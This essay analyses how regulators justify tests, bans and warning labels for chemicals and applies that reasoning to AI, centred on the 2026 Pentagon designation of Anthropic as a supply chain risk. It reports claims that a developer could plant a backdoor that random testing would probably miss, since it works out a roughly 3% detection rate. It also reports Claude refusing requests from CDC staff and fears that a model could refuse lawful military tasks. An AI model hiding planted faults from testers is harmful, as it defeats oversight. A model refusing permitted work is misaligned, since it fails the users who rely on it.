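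Chemical manufacturers sued, arguing that before the EPA could require tests of 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), it had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. In the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), Chief Judge Wald upheld the EPA's view that it needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting such a risk. The agency had to have grounds to suspect both that workers were exposed to EHA and that the amount could harm them.

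Wald relied on a House committee's explanation of section 4. The committee wrote that the section would be pointless if the EPA had to find that a chemical actually presented an unreasonable risk before ordering tests, because an agency that knew that much should be regulating the chemical. The committee also ruled out orders based on "mere conjecture or speculation". Wald concluded that Congress had left the EPA to choose a standard between conjecture and "more likely than not".

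Nobody had measured how much EHA reached workers' skin. The EPA inferred that some did, based on the number of people handling it, the roughly 100 plants that processed it, and tasks such as filling and emptying drums. No federal rule required gloves. The industry responded with a survey of glove use, but the results supported the EPA's inference. A quarter of the companies reported that skin contact occasionally happened, and 8% did not tell their workers to wear gloves. The researchers questioned managers rather than workers and told them their answers would be used against the EPA's proposal, so the true figures may well have been higher.

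The companies also argued that rare, brief contact could not justify a test. Wald disagreed, because the EPA had concluded that even a single exposure to some chemicals might harm a developing fetus. The evidence that EHA was one of these chemicals came from animals that had received 10 to 30 times the dose the agency expected from a spill. In one study, the rate of harm to fetuses was 71.1% among exposed animals and 4.4% among the others. The EPA called one of its main studies "inappropriate for assessing human risk". Wald accepted it anyway, since the Act calls for tests when existing studies are inadequate. She quoted another appeals court, which had said the agency's task was to demonstrate "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty".

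Congress had wanted courts to conduct a "searching review" of the EPA's reasons, and Wald went through the studies one by one. The standard of review was therefore fairly strict, while the standard of proof was low. The EPA had to point to real facts, but those facts only had to support a suspicion.

A suspicion is enough because information is usually much cheaper than a ban. Suppose that a ban would cost C = $100 million, that the chemical will do H = $1 billion of harm if it is dangerous, and that a perfectly reliable test costs T = $1 million. By the C/H formula, the EPA should ban the chemical without testing it only if the probability of danger, p, is above 10%. If p is lower and there is no test, the agency does nothing, and the public loses p × H on average. With a test, the public pays T, plus C whenever the result is bad and a ban follows, which comes to T + p × C. The test is worth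 ordering when this is the smaller sum, that is, when

p > T / (H − C).

Here the threshold is 1/900, or about 0.11%, so the probability of harm needed to justify a test is about one-ninetieth of that needed to justify a ban. If the test detected only half of all dangerous chemicals, the threshold would rise to 0.22%. The formula leaves out any harm the chemical does during testing, for which the EPA gave the manufacturers up to 18 months.

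A mistaken test order also does limited damage, because companies can keep selling the chemical. By the time Wald ruled, the EHA manufacturers had already submitted all their results. The EPA argued that nothing was left to decide, but the case survived only because exporters of EHA still had to send the agency a notice.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Wald upheld the EPA's reading under *Chevron* and expressly left open whether the industry's reading was also permissible. A court interpreting "may present" in a new AI law would now have to choose between such readings itself. If the law also contained the phrase "presents or will present", the contrast would still favour a low standard for "may present".

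The EPA argued in part that EHA is chemically similar to valproic acid, which harms embryos, and Congress had expected the agency to make such comparisons. This argument would easily apply to AI, where a regulator could order tests of a new model because models with similar training had shown dangerous abilities.

### Asbestos and the least burdensome rule

The EPA knew far more about asbestos than about EHA. Breathing asbestos dust can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (another cancer) and asbestosis (a lung disease). In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies, the agency banned almost all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban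 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

Section 6 required the EPA to protect people "using the least burdensome requirements". The Act listed the agency's options, which Judge Smith read as running from the heaviest, a complete ban, to the lightest, notices to customers and the public. In between were bans on particular uses, then warning labels, then record-keeping. Smith held that the EPA had to start with the lightest option and work upwards, considering the costs and benefits of each. It could ban asbestos only if no lighter option would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

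The EPA had instead compared two situations, the existing rules and no asbestos at all. It believed that no exposure was safe, so it did not work out how many lives a milder rule would save. Smith objected that this comparison would justify banning nearly anything, since removing almost any product would make the world safer.

Brakes show why the missing comparison mattered. The EPA expected its ban on brakes and similar products to save about 102 lives. The companies claimed that stricter controls could reduce workplace exposure from these products by up to 90%. If exposure fell by 90% and deaths fell in proportion, the controls would save about 92 people and a ban would save about ten more. The EPA would then have had to explain why ten further deaths were unacceptable, which it never did, though it may have had a good answer.

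Over the whole rule, the EPA's figures imply a cost of between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life. Smith looked at each type of product separately and found that this average concealed large differences. The Fifth Circuit quoted these estimates from the EPA:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
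| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the lives saved, at comparatively low cost. Smith declined to say how much society should spend to save a life. But he thought an agency willing to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of one had made its economic review "meaningless".

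The table makes the bans look somewhat worse than they were, because the EPA counted only the lives it would save by 2000. A worker who was 20 at the time would face the danger for more than thirty years after 2000. The agency called the later lives an "unquantified" benefit and argued that they justified the expense. Smith replied that the agency could not choose a short period, leave most of the benefit unmeasured and then rely on that benefit being large. This seems right, and a longer period might not have justified the ban on pipe anyway. Even if the ban had saved three times as many lives for the same money, each life would have cost $14 million to $25 million.

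Smith's view of discounting would have reduced the benefits further. The EPA discounted each life from the date of exposure, but Smith wanted it to discount from the date when the person would have become ill, which for asbestos is often decades later. At 3% a year, preventing an illness thirty years from now counts 41% as much as preventing one today. Some commentators reject discounting lives at all, but Smith answered that the EPA had discounted the costs, and that treating costs and benefits differently would distort the comparison.

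Smith also worried about what would replace asbestos. Most new cars already had non-asbestos brakes, but older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and engineers commissioned by the EPA could not say that the replacements would be safe. A ban might therefore have caused more deaths on the road than it prevented from cancer. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, whose manufacture involves a carcinogen. In separate proceedings, the EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. Smith required the agency to compare a substitute's risks with those of asbestos once someone produced credible evidence that the substitute was dangerous, but he did not expect it to seek out and test every substitute.

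The same objection could arise if a regulator withdrew an AI model and its users moved to one with weaker safeguards. Under a "least burdensome" rule, the regulator would also have to show that it could not control the danger by requiring stronger safeguards or limiting who could use the model.

The EPA also lost because of how it had handled its evidence. For some products it had no direct measurements of exposure, so it made estimates from similar activities. These raised the estimated number of lives saved from 120 to 168, but the EPA announced them only after the hearings had closed. In the leaded petrol case, the D.C. Circuit had tolerated late studies that the EPA placed in a public file. The Fifth Circuit held that publishing the underlying data was not enough, because the companies had no chance to challenge the method.

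The part of the ban that survived covered products that nobody was making, importing or processing in the United States when the EPA issued the rule. The companies pointed out that the EPA had estimated the risk from these products as zero. Smith upheld the ban because the risk would return if the products did, and the Act covers a chemical that "will present" a risk. The EPA had less evidence of danger from these products than from brakes, but banning them cost almost nothing because it didn't close any factories or require drivers to find new brakes.

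Smith required a great deal of analysis for a wider ban. If the EPA had to assess seven types of measure for each of a dozen products, it would need 84 comparisons before it considered any combination of measures. The court said that Congress had not required an exhaustive cost-benefit analysis, but given the court's criticisms, the EPA could hardly do less. The EPA could still have tried again with a narrower rule, and Smith came close to telling it that a ban on asbestos brakes for new cars would succeed. Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA stopped using its power to prohibit chemicals after the ruling, and that people long considered the Act a "dead letter". Congress amended the Act in 2016, and the EPA issued a rule on chrysotile, one form of asbestos, in 2024. The 1991 ruling therefore interprets the Act's original wording and may not describe what the EPA has to prove today.

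### Virginiamycin: a ban without a proven link

European judges have upheld a ban that rested on much weaker evidence than the EPA had about asbestos. Farmers used to add small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors used related drugs to treat infections in people, and many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to humans. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed.

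At that point nobody had proved that the practice caused resistance in humans. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin was not an immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm, and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the drug's only manufacturer in the world, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The court refused in September 2002, according to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

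The judges applied the precautionary principle, which allows EU institutions to act under scientific uncertainty without waiting for a danger to become "fully apparent". But they held that a measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). A measure requires some probability of harm, supported by scientific data. The institutions may decide how much risk is acceptable, but they may not aim for zero risk, which Pfizer had accused them of doing.

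This is very close to the standard that Wald approved for EHA, where the evidence also had to be more than conjecture. In the United States, evidence of that strength entitled the EPA to ask for tests, while in Europe it was enough to take a product off the market.

Part of the explanation is that this ban was milder than a ban on asbestos would have been. Pigs and chickens would grow more slowly, but four other antibiotics remained available for feed, and the Council described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. The possible harm was serious, and the judges considered resistance "virtually irreversible". In the C/H formula, C was modest and H was large, so a small probability of harm could justify acting. The law differed too. The European institutions had to show that the ban was proportionate, but they did not have to reject every milder option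 in turn, and the court would intervene only if they had made a manifest error.

The judges did insist on scientific advice. An institution that rejects its experts' opinion must give reasons of at least equal scientific quality. In the virginiamycin case, the Council and the Commission relied on scientific studies and on parts of the committee's own analysis. They also used a new Danish experiment on live rats, which the committee had dismissed in one sentence without giving reasons. The judges thought the institutions should normally have obtained a proper opinion on the experiment, but excused them because they already knew enough to interpret the results.

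Segnana approves of the ruling because elected governments, not scientists, should decide which risks society will accept. That argument is convincing about acceptable risk, but whether resistance passes from pigs to people is a question of fact, and the institutions also disagreed with their experts about how strongly the evidence supported an answer. The duty to give reasons equal in quality to the experts' is therefore the main protection against a government that invokes precaution to justify a decision it has already made for other reasons.

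The maker of bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, had an even stronger complaint because the committee had given no opinion on that drug. The judges still upheld the ban. They accepted that the Council could exclude from feed any antibiotic that doctors also used, based on what scientists knew about related drugs.

### Titanium dioxide: what a warning label has to prove

A court can annul a cancer warning even though the warning leaves the product on sale and might be expected to need less evidence than a ban. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as presumed to cause cancer when inhaled. The risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency preferred a lower category, "suspected" carcinogen, and the European Commission agreed. The classification applied to powder in which at least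 1% of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across. Manufacturers and users of the pigment challenged the classification, and the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) annulled it in November 2022.

EU classification rules address hazard, not risk. The Commission did not have to show how much titanium dioxide people breathe, whereas Stevens had required OSHA to show this for benzene. The Commission still needed reliable and acceptable studies, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes, and the committee's opinion depended heavily on a single experiment in which rats had developed lung tumours.

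The companies argued that the rats had inhaled too much dust for the result to mean anything. When lungs hold more dust than they can clear, the lasting inflammation can lead to tumours. The Commission's theory also involved some impairment of clearance. According to a note attached to the classification, reproduced in the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to interfere significantly with clearance. The dispute was about whether the rats' lungs had been so overloaded that the experiment was unreliable.

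To check this, the committee had to calculate the dust's volume in the lungs by dividing its mass by its density. It used the density of individual particles, but very small particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, and the gaps between them make a clump less dense than solid material. If the solid has a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, for example, 10 milligrams fill 2.5 cubic millimetres. If clumping halves the density, they fill 5 cubic millimetres, twice the volume the committee's method would give. According to the National Law Review, the General Court rejected as implausible the committee's conclusion that the overload was acceptable, and held that the Commission had repeated the committee's "manifest error".

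France and the Commission appealed, complaining that the judges had done the scientists' job. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) announced that the court had accepted this complaint but still ruled against them. It held that the General Court should not have decided whether the density figure was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. It upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account when it judged the study. The committee had never examined whether clumping affected its calculation.

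So EU judges may ask whether experts considered a relevant fact, but may not decide a disputed scientific question. The two are hard to separate, since a judge can't call clumping relevant without some view of how lungs and dust behave. But the distinction matters in practice to the regulator, because if the committee now considered clumping and explained why the experiment was still reliable, a court would have much less reason to interfere than if judges had settled on a density themselves.

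The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, calls the ruling contradictory and fears that it will encourage industry to challenge other classifications. The ruling isn't really contradictory, because a lower court can reach the right result for a wrong reason. The fear is more reasonable, because any long scientific opinion will leave something out, and a company with enough money can usually find an expert to say that the omission mattered. Courts can limit such challenges by asking whether the missing factor could have changed the conclusion, as clumping plausibly could.

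The EPA, by contrast, could admit that its studies of EHA were flawed and still win, because an agency that orders a test claims only to be in doubt. An agency that puts a cancer warning on a product makes a claim about the product itself, and customers may act on it, so the agency needs a reliable study even to call the product a "suspected" carcinogen.

The General Court also objected more broadly that titanium dioxide lacks the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which EU law requires for a substance to be classified as a carcinogen. The court attributed the tumours to the amount of dust that built up in the lungs, not to the particles themselves. Other dusts that dissolve poorly and are not very toxic have the same effect.

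Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, thought this reading was too narrow. She argued that an intrinsic property can depend on a substance's form or physical state as well as its chemistry. Her view fits the purpose of a hazard label better, since most poisons are harmless in small enough amounts and we still consider them intrinsically toxic. The General Court's point about other dusts is harder to dismiss. If any fine dust would have caused the same tumours, a warning on titanium dioxide alone might lead a paint factory to switch to another powder that is just as dangerous.

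A law that classified AI models by their abilities would raise a similar difficulty. Some abilities appear only after a user has connected the model to other software or trained it further, and legislators would have to decide whether these belong to the model. The Court of Justice declined to examine the "intrinsic property" argument because it could decide the appeal without it, so the EU's chemical rules contain no settled answer to copy.

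## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude: two courts, two definitions of risk

American judges have already decided whether the way a developer trains an AI model can make it a risk, though under military purchasing laws. In March 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems. It relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal judge in California struck down the designation under one statute on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other on 25 September, by two votes to one.

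### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputed these facts, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

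Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software might identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not have a veto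 over operations.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

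### Two statutes

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March under two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried about attacks on military computer systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to its use. The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical terms.

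| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the system or product | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
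| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Milder measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |

The two statutes let the Pentagon refuse to buy from a supplier and stop its contractors from using that supplier in certain work, but neither takes a product off the market. Businesses and private customers could still use Claude, and the government did not restrict particular Anthropic models until it issued an export-control order in June.

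Lin acknowledged that the Pentagon can pick a different AI company without proof of danger. But it had to justify officially labelling Anthropic a security risk and interfering with contracts between other companies. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### What Anthropic was able to do

The government's case in California rested on a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

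Anthropic answered that it had no such control. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test that model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

The government offered no evidence against this account. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or switch off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

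The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Anthropic could try this because it trains each version, but every other developer could do the same with its own models. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found no explanation for why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a planted fault.

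The government could have made a better argument on this point, because tests are poor at finding rare faults. Suppose a developer trained a model to fail on one request in 100,000. If testers tried 3,000 requests at random, their chance of seeing even one failure would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3,000, or about 3%. This shows that a saboteur might succeed, but it gives no reason to think that Anthropic is one.

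Anthropic also shapes Claude's behaviour openly, which became central in the other case. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how the company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A model trained this way might refuse a lawful military task without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

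This trained behaviour is separate from the two contractual limits that started the dispute. Lin found that Anthropic could neither enforce those limits technically nor see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. If the Pentagon had broken them, the installed model would have kept working. Anthropic could have complained or trained the next version differently.

### What had already happened

The government also relied on incidents, including one in 2025 when Claude refused some requests from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the CDC suspected bad faith or was unhappy with the solution.

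In the second incident, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. The evidence in California did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

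Michael's memorandum also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer could reasonably see it as an obstacle during an operation.

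The CDC's experience is evidence from actual use that Claude's training can stop a government user from completing a task. None of the incidents suggests that Anthropic ever secretly tampered with a model. The Pentagon began auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, looking for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

### California: an adversary's sabotage

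Lin held that section 3252 is about hostile parties who act covertly. The Senate committee behind it had worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A supplier that openly refuses a contract term is doing something quite different.

The government replied that Anthropic's hostile public statements and its questions about the military operation showed that the company might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. It asked Lin to defer to this prediction. She answered that even with the greatest deference, the government had no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage. Under this standard, the government needed only some factual reason to suspect sabotage and did not have to show that it was likely. The standard is close to the "more-than-theoretical basis"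 that the EPA needed before it could order tests of a chemical.

Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence.

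These facts are strong evidence that officials did not fear sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply military software. They are much weaker evidence about whether officials worried that Anthropic's limits would hinder the military. That worry would have eased or ended if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The Pentagon had also failed to follow the statute's procedure. Hegseth had to determine in writing that milder measures were not reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He made that determination, but neither the evidence nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any alternatives. Regulations also required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but the Pentagon used one from Michael. Michael said his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganisation, but he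 was also negotiating the contract.

The Pentagon's most obvious alternative was to use the ordinary purchasing rules to stop buying Claude, with the help Amodei had offered. The government argued that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had never raised that problem in his memorandum and that ordinary rules can also exclude subcontractors. But the rule she cited does not cover commercial off-the-shelf products, so the Pentagon might have been able to show a gap in the rule if it had done the analysis.

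Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic was easier to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

### Criticism and notice

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's actions. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk increased as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove it would have taken the same actions without the criticism.

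The government argued that Anthropic would have posed the same risk if it had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The government had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, she reasoned, signing the contract would not have protected Anthropic from the designation.

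Lin held that due process required the government to warn Anthropic and hear its reply before acting, unless the matter was urgent. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. A warning would have let Anthropic correct Michael's main claim, which was a technical mistake. China Telecom, by contrast, had not disputed on appeal what its network could do.

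Anthropic lost on one of its main claims, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin otherwise ruled largely in its favour and granted an injunction, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit: what Anthropic does

The second case had gone badly for Anthropic since April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the matter. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary with the court's docket, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

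Judge Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Rao joined. Katsas rejected Anthropic's argument that section 4713, like section 3252, is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade group, he read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

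Under that definition, much of the proof came from Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude. The company admitted that it builds in restrictions to prevent certain tasks. Katsas wrote that those restrictions had stopped government users "on more than one occasion" and that the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk.

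Anthropic's strongest technical answer carries much less weight if the danger is a refusal that Anthropic trained into the model, because the Pentagon can suffer from that refusal even though Anthropic cannot change the model afterwards. Testing helps, but only with the requests that testers think to try. At the hearing in May, Katsas was concerned that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

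Section 4713 also required Hegseth to find that no milder measure was reasonably available. The majority must have accepted that finding, because it held that he had not exceeded any limit on his authority. The risk it described came from contractors' use of Claude as well as the Pentagon's. Refusing to buy Claude directly would not have stopped a contractor from building Claude into its own product, which is a fair reason to restrict more than direct purchases. It is less clear why a contract clause banning Claude from particular systems would not have been enough.

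The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief that it had received one document on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. The statute allows officials to act first if the matter is urgent. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which seems inconsistent with urgency. But software can be both dangerous and hard to replace, so starting the removal may have been urgent even if finishing it would be slow.

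Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he observed that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term.

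### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson thought section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not rule on the free-speech claim. She used the same methods of interpretation as the majority, and the law's history, to conclude that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

The text partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. That favours Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the other acts might count without malice. "Any person" is also broader than "an adversary", though it might mean only that the saboteur can be anyone.

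Henderson also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a supplier will secretly sabotage its model, and a 99% chance that the model will openly refuse some lawful request. If the statute covers only sabotage, officials need evidence about the first probability, which is very hard to get. If it covers any control over what the model does, they can rely on the second, which the supplier's published policies may be enough to prove.

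The practical worry behind the majority's reading is still serious. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. A commander who relies on a model needs to know whether it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed even if no one intended harm. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still avoid that danger by buying from someone else, but it would have to treat the problem as a purchasing decision instead of treating Anthropic as a security threat.

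### Wording and evidence

The courts disagree partly because they applied different statutes. A judge could consistently decide that Anthropic is not "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system under section 3252, but is a "person" who might "manipulate" a product under section 4713. Lin's ruling on the first statute and Katsas's on the second can therefore both be right about the definitions.

The wording also affected which capability evidence mattered. Lin looked for evidence of secret interference and found that the government had abandoned its main claim. Katsas needed only evidence that Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse, which the company describes publicly.

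The statutes do not explain the other differences. Both require officials to rule out milder measures, but Lin demanded reasoning and found none, while the majority let Hegseth's conclusion stand. Katsas cited the need for "more deference" on national security, whereas Lin thought deference could not make up for missing analysis. The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Lin saw the CDC's trouble as a technical problem that Anthropic had helped to fix, while Katsas treated refused requests as proof that the restrictions affect government work. Lin gave weight to Amodei's assurance about the military operation, but Katsas emphasised the doubt the episode had created.

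The free-speech rulings conflict more directly. Both courts looked at the same social media posts and the same few weeks of negotiation, but they assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Lin found that criticism had played a substantial part, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. Under the test as Katsas stated it, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. That difference can decide a case in which officials had mixed motives.

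Katsas had good evidence that the refusal mattered. Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept his terms by a deadline, and he carried out the threat when the deadline passed. It seems very unlikely that he would have done so if Anthropic had agreed. Lin's evidence is better on the narrower question of why the Pentagon did more than end the contract. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would look for another supplier, but not why it would label Anthropic a danger to the country. Michael's memorandum listed public criticism as one of the reasons for the label.

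The rulings on notice are also hard to reconcile. Section 4713 sets out when officials may delay notice, but it can't reduce what the Constitution requires. Lin found no urgency and wanted Anthropic to have a chance to object first, while the D.C. Circuit was satisfied with a chance to object afterwards.

The government's concession in California also creates a problem for the majority's reading. If Claude is no riskier than other models, every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests could qualify as a supply chain risk under section 4713. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to sign the contract. China Telecom was controlled by a foreign government, which is much stronger evidence than Anthropic's refusal that a company might misuse its capabilities. The statute still requires an exclusion to be necessary, so other developers are not automatically at risk. But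 if courts rarely question a finding of necessity, the main limit in practice is the Secretary's own discretion over whom to exclude.

### Rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's judgment and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

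Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case, and argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements describe different threats. The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

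A separate appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and the government appealed on 2 April. The Ninth Circuit then paused the case, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

For now, Anthropic's victory in California does not get Claude back into the Pentagon's supply chain, because the exclusion under section 4713 still stands.

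## The June 2026 export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

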